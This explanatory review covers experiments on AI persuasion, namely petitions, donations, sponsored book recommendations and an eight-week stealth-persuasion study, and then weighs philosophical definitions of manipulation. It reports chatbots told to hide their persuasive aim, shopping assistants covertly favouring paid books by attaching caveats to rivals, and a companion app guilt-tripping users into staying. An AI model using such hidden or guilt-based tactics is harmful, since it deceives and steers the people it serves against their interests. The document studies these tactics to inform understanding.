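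Suppose the campaign for a 20 mph limit starts a petition. Dana opposes the limit, so the chatbot has to change her opinion before she will sign. Her neighbor Tom has supported the limit for years but has never gotten around to telling the council, so another fact about road injuries won't make much difference to him. He might sign simply because somebody asked while he had his phone in his hand.

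Some experiments hint at a gap between opinion and action. In research by Costello and colleagues, models talked participants into conspiracy theories but hardly changed what those participants would post about the theories. The AI companion Jessie kept people chatting without giving them a reason to stay.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Several of the researchers had also worked on the UK policy studies. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the suffering of mother pigs. Most then chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign and to hide that aim. The control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

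Everyone could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step as signers. Signing a petition is a small act, but it takes more commitment than moving a slider on a survey.

The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used different prompts, some newer models and two new petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that models became better at getting people to sign.

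In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive model gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus, although the model had been instructed to get a signature. They also clicked a little more in a tedious task that earned money for the organization, but that effect disappeared when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

### Facts changed opinions more than they changed signatures

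The effect on support for the petition did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing it in either experiment. If opinions and actions respond to the same things, the chats that change opinions most should also produce the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation, and the correlation across the resulting 15 versions of the persuader was 0.05. The correlation across the eight strategies in the second experiment was 0.18.

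With so few versions to compare, these correlations are very imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The researchers found no evidence of a correlation, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

Comparing the prompts is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. But the facts prompt raised signing by 12 points, while the other prompts raised it by 13. In the second experiment, the same approach was among the best at changing opinions but ranked last for signatures.

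People's own reports fit this pattern. When people said they learned more from a version of the persuader, that version also tended to change opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were weakly negative, at −0.15 and −0.16.

These results are a serious problem for extending the facts view from opinions to actions, but they don't show that facts are useless for getting people to act. In the second experiment, a model that led with facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, though it did no better than models that used other methods.

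One explanation is that the chats affected different people in different ways. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among people who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Facts might persuade some people like Dana, while people like Tom already agree and only need a prompt to act. The supporters had less room to move up the opinion scale, but a check by the researchers suggested that this did not explain the difference.

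### Eight ways to get a signature

The second experiment assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies and about 2,000 to the control group. The examples in the table are invented and refer to a hypothetical petition for the 20 mph limit.

| Strategy | What it told the model to do | Example | Effect on signing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega | Use any of the other seven, or none | Any of those below | +23.7 |
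| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | "Could you sign it now, before you start dinner?" | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an intention and then a pledge | "You want children to be safe. Will you say so publicly?" | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice | "Imagine getting that phone call from the school." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
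| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You're someone who stands up for your neighbors." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | "How would you feel if a child got hurt and you hadn't signed?" | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | "With 80 more names, the council has to debate this." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
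| Issue information | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | "Cars take much longer to stop from 30 than from 20." | +16.2 |

All eight strategies increased signing. Given the group sizes, the margin of error is up to about 4 points for each estimate and up to about 4.4 points for a comparison between two strategies. The 7.5-point gap between the mega strategy and issue information is therefore too large to attribute to chance, but the 2.5-point gap between mega and implementation intentions could be due to chance.

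The four strategies in the middle of the table must average about 19 points, because the overall effect was 19.7:

(8 × 19.7 − 23.7 − 21.2 − 20.6 − 16.2) / 4 ≈ 19.0.

Emotional activation tests an emotional appeal directly, which the UK policy studies did not do. It was at least as good as facts about the issue at getting signatures, and possibly as much as 4.4 points better. That difference is about the size of the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't establish that outrage and empathy work better than facts. Emotional activation also didn't stand out from the other methods. Helping people plan to sign, which needs little feeling or evidence, had a higher estimate, and anticipated regret, which also works by arousing a feeling, was in the same middle group.

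Genç and colleagues similarly found no significant difference in donations between emotional and rational chatbots. The two approaches may have overlapped in both studies, since accurate facts about how farms confine mother pigs are also upsetting. Participants' ratings suggest that each strategy produced its intended experience more than the others, but it may have produced those too.

Perhaps the most important result is that the strategies differed much less in their effects on signing the petition than in their effects on support for it. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, a more than tenfold difference, while the least effective strategy for signing still had about two thirds of the effect of the best.

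This could be because all eight prompts told the model to get people to sign. A polite, direct request from a chatbot may produce most of the signatures, whatever else the chatbot says. The control group had the same chance to sign but had not spent seven minutes with a model instructed to get their signatures. To test this explanation, researchers would need a ninth group in which the model asked for a signature without offering facts, emotional appeals or plans.

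### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth study of their comparison between models and skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 with one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 had a conversation unrelated to the charity.

The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The model had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, which is the impact information strategy from the petition experiment.

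| Persuader | Extra donation per £1 bonus, compared with the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| Difference | 14.7 pence | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The model increased the share of people who donated by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Donors who talked to the model also gave 12.9 pence more on average.

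The kind of fact matters, even if this result might seem to favor facts in general after the petition result. Tom may know that speeding cars are dangerous and still doubt that his signature will make any difference. Evidence that it will gives him a reason to sign, while another statistic about accidents gives him little. People could therefore respond to reasons in their actions as well as their opinions, as long as the reasons bear on the action.

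The donation study can't confirm this, however, because the model used only one strategy. It might have raised just as much by telling sad stories. As usual, the model could also write faster and at greater length than humans who had to type, and the canvassers were used to talking to people in person.

The researchers asked people how the conversation had affected them, with two questions on each of seven mechanisms. These were the same as in the petition experiment, without the mega strategy that combines them. People rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven, including emotion. The largest gaps were 15.0 points for implementation intentions, 12.6 for commitment escalation and 10.3 for impact information.

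These ratings could mean that the model succeeded by doing everything better. Its longer messages may have had room for facts, sympathy and a suggestion about how to give. But its instructions covered only impact information, which had just the third-largest gap. Either the model did many things it hadn't been told to do, or the ratings are a poor measure of what it did.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. People also rated the model as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and liking it could have raised all the other ratings. Even if every rating were accurate, we couldn't tell which quality produced the donations, because all seven rose together.

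The effect on giving doesn't seem to have lasted. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either the model or the canvassers. People who donate once after a good appeal haven't necessarily become more generous or more committed to the charity.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

A model that asks people to sign a petition or donate is making an open request, even if it hides that it was instructed to ask. A shopping assistant can influence people without seeming to ask for anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book from a catalog of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

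Some people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under one of four sets of conditions.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
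| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Neither the search page nor the neutral chatbot raised that figure much, so people weren't just taking whatever a chatbot put first. Most of the increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and the results were similar for all five models.

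Much of the persuasion seems to have come from describing the sponsored books more favorably than the others. If a reader asks for a thriller, the chatbot could call the sponsored one "a gripping story that's perfect for you" and write a paragraph about the plot, then call another "a solid thriller, though some readers find it slow." Both descriptions might be true, but the chatbot mentions a drawback for only one of the books.

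The models routinely presented books without a sponsor less favorably than sponsored ones. In the version with open persuasion, they were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to unsponsored books and 42 points more likely to give them flat, cursory descriptions. They also wrote 67 fewer words about them. They rarely made outright fabrications about sponsored books.

Caveats about the alternatives were the strongest predictor that someone would choose a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives and then by personalization. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so these are only correlations.

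This analysis also can't rule out a role for emotion. The models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books almost every time, so researchers can't tell whether people would have chosen differently without that language.

### Few shoppers noticed, and most kept their choice

After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the chatbot had favored. The detection score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the group with open persuasion, only 22.3% noticed anything, but those people were usually right about which books, with an average accuracy of 80.1%. Multiplying the two gives the score in the table:

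0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179.

People could identify the promoted books once they suspected something, but most never suspected anything. When the model was told to be subtle, only 14.6% noticed any bias. It was also less persuasive, partly because it treated the other books more fairly.

The low score in the labeled group is harder to interpret. Those people had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and they could see which ones. Some may have thought that promotion didn't count as bias if it was disclosed.

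The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points, so they could have had no effect or lowered the share by as much as 12 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that a label did little to reduce persuasion about policy, but disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced it on all 60 issues. A reader who sees "Sponsored" knows that someone paid for the book's placement, but she may not realize that the chatbot's lukewarm description of the other book is part of the same promotion.

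People could then keep the book they had chosen or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots must have really convinced people, because those who had only gone along with a suggestion would have taken the money more often.

That is possible, but the books cost $7.40 on average, and about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to the book they chose. Most people evidently didn't value their choice much, with or without a persuasive chatbot. Steering someone between two mortgages may be much harder than steering her between two books she hardly wants.

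The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. If 35% had kept it at first, about one in seven of them changed their minds. The rest still chose the book, perhaps because they liked it or didn't mind being steered toward it.

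The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that the labels hadn't given them the information they needed.

### Getting people to listen

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation, and some writers think this makes the results a poor guide to what AI persuasion can do in the world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is the easy part and getting their attention is much harder. The researchers who ran the petition experiments similarly suggest that winning attention may do more to get people to act than choosing the right technique.

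US campaigns have begun to test this with chatbots that text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one used by Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, but only with people who reply. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one company that runs them said that about 5–10% of people do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% did.

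A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply. If every reply led to a conversation that changed 21 people in 100 from one side of a policy question to the other, which is about the best a researcher could hope for in a paid experiment, the campaign would change

100,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 ≈ 357 minds,

or about 0.4% of the people it texted. With a 10% reply rate, it would change 2,100. Both figures are probably too high, since many people who reply will soon stop, and changing someone's view of a policy doesn't necessarily change her vote.

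But people who reply to a campaign may already support it, and the petition chats moved supporters like these to act. A chatbot that changes few minds could still get supporters to donate or turn out, though reply rates alone can't show how often.

Once a campaign has to pay to reach people, the savings from using a language model also look modest, enough to help the campaign but hardly enough to transform politics. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a language model, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

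Tadepalli concludes that the persuasion seen in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet they did badly, and polls in important races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also notes that the first five foreign influence operations that OpenAI reported, all of which used its models, gained almost no real audience.

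The evidence from the election is weak. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. An ad is also different from a conversation, even if a model made both. An effect of half a point could matter a lot in a close race but would be too small to see in a national result. The influence operations are better evidence that good text doesn't find an audience by itself, but OpenAI first reported on them in 2024, and models have improved a lot since then.

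### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A field experiment from November 2026 avoids most of these problems. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

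Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were about the same size, an effect of 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

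This is the best evidence so far that the gap between experiments and ordinary life is large. The same design produced a big effect when people had the conversation and almost none when the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. But the two treatments differed both in how openly the chatbot argued and in how much people heard about the policy. If most people rarely discussed economic policy with a chatbot, the tiny effect reflects how few chances it had to persuade them rather than resistance to its arguments.

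The shopping experiment suggests that hidden persuasion works much better when people have come to the chatbot for advice on the choice it is meant to influence. A shopper has already given the chatbot her attention and is about to make a choice. Getting people's attention is therefore harder for a campaign that texts strangers than for a company whose assistant people already consult about what to buy. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30–45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products.

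Kalla measured opinions over eight weeks, while Salvi and colleagues measured a choice in a single session. A field experiment could measure choices over several months by giving people a shopping assistant, randomly varying whether it favors sponsored products, and recording what they buy with their own money. It could also show whether people eventually notice the steering, since a few disappointing purchases would give them more reason to suspect it.

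## Whether persuasion without argument is manipulation

The shopping chatbots steered people toward sponsored books while saying very little that was false, and the AI companion Jessie kept people chatting without giving them a reason to stay. Many people would call both manipulative. But defining manipulation as persuasion without argument would exclude the shopping chatbots, because they gave readers plenty of information about the books, and would include a charity that shows donors a photograph of a starving child.

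Philosophers disagree about which forms of persuasion without argument are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or play on one of her fears. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but charm and nagging seem to have little in common. A good definition has to explain what these tactics share without also counting honest warnings and sincere appeals to sympathy as manipulation.

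### Bypassing reason

On the simplest account, manipulation changes what people do without involving their reasoning. The best example is a subliminal advertisement, a message such as "Drink Coke" that appears too briefly for anyone to notice. If such advertisements worked as well as people imagine, viewers would buy a drink without considering whether they wanted one.

Few real tactics bypass a person's reasoning. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do and takes her guilt into account. False claims depend on reasoning even more. If the campaign's chatbot falsely tells Dana that the main roads will keep their speed limit, she changes her mind because she correctly works out what that would mean for her drive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons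 rather than bypass it.

Loosening the account to call any influence other than a reason manipulative would make it too broad. It would then cover dressing up for a job interview, since a smart suit is poor evidence of how someone will do the job.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence people manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage" their ability to think a choice over, and more manipulative the further it falls short. By this standard, a sign warning of deer on a remote road isn't manipulative, a subliminal advertisement is, and a vivid presentation about the advantages of a mortgage is a borderline case. Sunstein leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose, because how much thought is enough depends on the decision.

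Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, objects that some responses properly involve no deliberation, and that a manipulator can corrupt them with "bad inputs". Suppose a lonely man comes to like a companion app because it seems delighted to hear from him. People don't usually reason their way into liking someone, and there is nothing wrong with that. If the company faked the delight to sell him a subscription, the problem is the fake signal, not his failure to reflect. Sunstein acknowledges in a footnote that such cases may fall outside his definition. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) may cover more of them, because it describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective choice, which includes many forms of trickery.

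### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, our beliefs are true and we pay attention to the relevant ones. We most want what we believe we have most reason to do, and our emotions suit the situation and draw our attention to what matters in it. Noggle holds that a person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone away from these ideals.

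This account explains why manipulation takes so many forms. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful, which is false, and then stirs up a jealousy that would be justified only if it were true. Noggle also describes Jill, who is anxious about possible layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her anxiety is reasonable and Jack has told her nothing false, but her job has no bearing on the decision.

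People often disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle judges the manipulator by the manipulator's own standards. Just as someone who says what he believes isn't lying, even if he is wrong, someone who tries to make you feel what he thinks you should feel isn't manipulating you. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone by this standard, though he condemns the racist on other grounds. Nor would a campaigner be manipulating Dana if he terrified her because he thought every parent should be terrified, a conclusion many people would find hard to accept.

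Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly describes manipulation as making someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, but adds that this is typically not in the person's self-interest. That fits most cases people complain about. A chatbot that gets a smoker to quit by inventing a study is a less clear case, because the smoker is better off but the chatbot still seems to have manipulated him.

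Noggle's original account also has trouble explaining pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone may wear her parents down without giving them any false belief or inappropriate emotion. A 2025 version of the theory treats giving in under pressure as a different kind of mistake, in which people act against their own better judgment. Someone who has decided to go to bed but answers Jessie's plea anyway might be making that mistake.

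### Influence that people can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It usually works by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. In the shopping experiment, for example, readers knew they were talking to a chatbot about books, but most didn't realize that it was describing some books less favorably because nobody had paid to promote them.

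The account explains why people feel tricked when they find out that an adviser they thought was impartial was not. If they had known, they could have allowed for the bias, as they can with a salesperson they know earns a commission.

However, some manipulation is obvious. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* uses an example from Barnhill, in which Janice plans a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know exactly what her father is doing. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that someone who sees the pressure and gives in has either acted for a bad reason or been coerced, having had no real choice. This reply preserves the definition but excludes guilt trips, which are among the most familiar examples of manipulation.

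Klenk also argues that the account wrongly makes manipulation depend on the victim. If an influence has to stay hidden to be manipulative, it stops being manipulation when the victim notices it. In the shopping experiment, about a fifth of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias. On this account, the chatbot did not manipulate those people, even if it treated them the same way as everyone else. A definition based on the attempt to hide an influence would avoid this problem, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reserve "manipulation" for attempts that succeed.

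### Not caring whether people see the reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do so. Janice's father might have a good reason for her to stay home, such as a rise in street crime in New York. But he picks words that will make her feel guilty, and would have picked them even if she learned nothing about the city from them.

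Klenk first called this carelessness. In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness, when manipulators often plan their tricks with great care.

Klenk's account covers both hidden and open manipulation, but it also covers a lot of harmless behavior. A nurse who calms a panicking patient by speaking slowly and softly may not care whether her voice gives him a reason to be calm, in which case she counts as manipulating him. Klenk accepts consequences like this. Parents often use whatever gets a small child into a coat, which he counts as manipulation but thinks is often permissible. But if so much kindness is manipulative, calling a chatbot manipulative doesn't yet show that it has done anything wrong.

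Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which manipulation resembles a cluster of features, including secrecy, pressure and the use of psychological weaknesses, none of them necessary. That may be true of the ordinary word, but the proposed definitions agree on enough cases to test the simple rule that persuasion without argument is manipulative.

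### When a feeling fits the facts

Noggle imagines a friend who vividly describes starving children in Rwanda to make you feel sad enough to take their suffering seriously. The friend may have given you no new information, and the description works through pity. But pity is an appropriate response to starving children, and someone who knew about them and felt nothing would see the situation less accurately. Graphic images of the dangers of smoking or texting while driving can work the same way.

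An emotion can also help people act on something they already know. Dana knows that cars can kill children, but she may not think of that while she is worrying about her commute. If a driver hit a child on her street last year, a chatbot that reminds her of it makes a relevant fact harder to overlook. So the lack of an argument doesn't make an emotional appeal manipulative.

But it matters how much fear the facts support. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts inventing dangers as fearmongering, but also repeating minor ones and treating isolated incidents as trends. Suppose the accident was the only one on Dana's street in 20 years. The chatbot could mention it once and add that it was the only one. Or it could bring up the child in every message and write that this is "what is happening on our streets".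 Both versions contain the same true story, but the second is likely to leave Dana far more afraid than she should be.

The feeling also has to be relevant to the decision. If Dana's mother is ill, a chatbot may frighten Dana by mentioning how quickly we can lose the people we love. Her fear would be reasonable, but it would not be a reason to lower the speed limit, and the chatbot would be treating her as Jack treated Jill.

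The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we count appropriate appeals to emotion as rational persuasion, we still have to say which ones are appropriate, and that is close to the question a definition of manipulation was supposed to answer. We can partly answer it by checking facts. If an appeal describes an accident, for example, we can check whether it happened and how common such accidents are. But we can't check how much fear a given risk deserves, and two careful parents could disagree about that after looking at the same figures.

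### When true facts mislead

A persuader who sticks to facts can also be manipulative. Noggle counts true statements as manipulative if the speaker uses them to distract someone from what matters. He also counts some omissions, such as when a charity doesn't tell donors how much of their money goes to its fundraisers. Sunstein mentions a political advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context. He also discusses laws that require labels on genetically modified food. A true label can still lead people to think there is something to worry about, since they may wonder why else the government would require it.

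Two ways of stating the same fact can have different effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. Some framing is unavoidable, since the surgeon has to say one or the other first, but a particular choice of framing can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A chatbot also has to use some order and wording, but its operator is still responsible if those choices are meant to exploit people's mistakes.

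Leaving things out is harder to judge, because every message omits something. Dana expects a campaign to argue for one side, as jurors expect a lawyer to, and she can look for the other side elsewhere. But a reader who asks a shopping assistant for help expects it to compare the books fairly. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a relationship. This would explain why the same selection of facts seems acceptable from a campaign that identifies itself and objectionable from an adviser.

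A further problem is that language models can make more claims than a listener has time to check. In the 2026 comparison with skilled humans, they made about 37 claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds over 14 minutes. At two minutes per claim, Dana would need 74 minutes to check them all.

Nobody thinks an encyclopedia manipulates its readers by containing too many facts, but they can take as long as they like over an article, and its publisher usually has no stake in what they decide. Noggle describes manipulators who flood people with irrelevant information to distract them from what is relevant. This wouldn't apply if all 37 claims mattered to Dana's decision. El-Sayed and colleagues go further and say that arguments in technical language the listener can't understand are disguised manipulation, not rational persuasion. By the same reasoning, a stream of facts that Dana has no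 chance to evaluate would not be rational persuasion either, even though each sentence would be clear on its own.

Whether a dense conversation is manipulative may therefore depend on how the persuader handles the density. Campaigners who put their most important claims first, give sources and encourage Dana to come back tomorrow want her to be able to check what they say. If they instead ask her to sign before she has finished reading, they are relying on her not checking.

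### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, developed their account specifically for AI-generated text. Some writers use "persuasion" for every kind of influence, including threats, and others use it only for rational argument. El-Sayed and colleagues take a middle position. They count both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion, but treat coercion and exploitation as separate kinds of influence.

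They define both kinds of persuasion by the characteristics of a model's output. Rationally persuasive outputs are likely to influence people's behavior, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs are likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make people's decision-making worse or less their own.

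The last condition matters because people use mental shortcuts all the time, often sensibly. If a chatbot tells Dana that most road safety researchers support a lower limit, she may rely on the rule of thumb that experts are usually right. Appealing to that shortcut would be manipulative only if it were likely to make her decision worse, for example because the chatbot concealed that the researchers disagree.

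A single conversation can include persuasion with argument and persuasion without it. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about the benefits of exercise and then shame a client about his body. It makes more sense to call the shaming manipulative than to give the whole conversation one label.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation involves process harm because it interferes with people's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is any bad result of persuasion, and rational persuasion can cause it too. In their example, someone hears good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Nobody has manipulated the person, but the child may still get sick. Process harm can also occur when the outcome is good, as when a smoker quits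 because of an invented study and lives ten years longer.

AI companies' policies reportedly focus on outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. But the same message may affect readers differently. Advice to count calories could help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Someone examining a chatbot's replies can check them for threats, false claims of authority or made-up evidence, even without knowing how each reader will be affected.

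El-Sayed and colleagues rank techniques by inherent risk. Deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting, which makes people doubt their sense of reality, carry the most. Rapport ranks in the middle, and personalization carries the least, because a persuader can also tailor good reasons to a person. For example, telling someone in a hurry that the train is faster than driving doesn't make her decision worse. Personalization becomes more dangerous when combined with another technique, such as using someone's known anxiety to frighten them.

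They also overstate the case when they claim a widespread consensus that manipulation is harmful in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sarah Buss, who argues that people who fall for manipulation still make their own choices, and that some manipulation, such as in courtship, is benign or even valuable. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because it includes much of the tact that makes social life easier. Buss's and Cohen's views are more plausible for a friend who smooths over an awkward moment than for a campaign that sends the same guilt trip to a million people.

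Other considerations can outweigh any harm that manipulation does in itself. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) recommends separating the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. Most people would forgive a police officer who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was, although getting the answer honestly would have been better if it had been possible.

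### What a model can intend

Several of these accounts refer to the manipulator's intentions. In Noggle's account, the manipulator intends to lead someone astray, and in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, to hide something. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything in this sense, and some manipulative messages may come from a process that no person intended either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different website designs and keeps whichever ones increase sales. It could end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, or that it does so only in a looser sense of the word. We could also blame its designers for carelessness.

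The UK policy studies included a process much like this. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model picked the candidate reply it predicted would persuade the participant most. If a tearful story had scored higher than a relevant fact, the participant would have seen the story. We can tell from how this selection works that it is indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense, without deciding whether a model has a mind. The selected replies may well have been full of true and relevant facts, but Klenk's account would still count them as manipulative because of how the system picked them, regardless of what they said.

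The intention could instead come from the deployer, the company or campaign that uses the model. If a chatbot frightens parents with invented accidents because a campaign told it to, the campaign has manipulated them through the chatbot, as it could have done through a leaflet. But the deployer's intention isn't enough if the model doesn't comply. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly refused or argued against the theories, so propagandists giving it the same instructions would mostly have failed to manipulate anyone.

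A deployer can be responsible for manipulation without intending it. A company might tell a companion app only to keep users engaged, and the app might start using guilt trips without being told to. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only that you aim to get someone to do what you want and are reckless about how you do it. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely.

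Recklessness seems to be the right standard for blaming a deployer, since a company that rewards a system for engagement should expect it to do whatever increases engagement. But El-Sayed and colleagues' definition has an advantage for judging a particular message, because it requires us to know only how the message is likely to affect its reader.

### Five cases

Small details can change the verdict on a message, so these five cases spell them out:

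- Dense and true: the campaign's chatbot says who runs it and sends Dana 37 true, relevant claims that she has no time to check.
- Dense and partly false: the chatbot does the same, but a third of the claims are false. The campaign wanted as many facts as possible, and nobody checked them.
- Guilt at farewell: a user says good night to a companion app, which replies that it needs her and begs her to stay. The company designed this reply to keep people in the app.
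- Justified warning: the chatbot tells Dana, accurately and without exaggeration, that a driver hit a child on her street. The campaign thinks she ought to know.
- Sponsored recommendation: a shopping assistant praises a book that a publisher has paid it to promote and dwells on the flaws of equally good rivals. Everything it says is true, but it doesn't mention the payment.

The philosophers did not discuss these cases, so the table applies their definitions to them, and some of the verdicts are open to dispute.

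| Account | Dense and true | Dense and partly false | Guilt at farewell | Justified warning | Sponsored recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No | No |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Only if she has no fair chance to think | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | No | Only if the campaign means to mislead her | Yes, if the company thinks she has no reason to feel guilty | No | Yes |
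| Falling short of ideals, typically against self-interest (Barnhill) | No | Yes, if the errors work against her interests | Yes, if staying does | No | Yes, if another book would suit her better |
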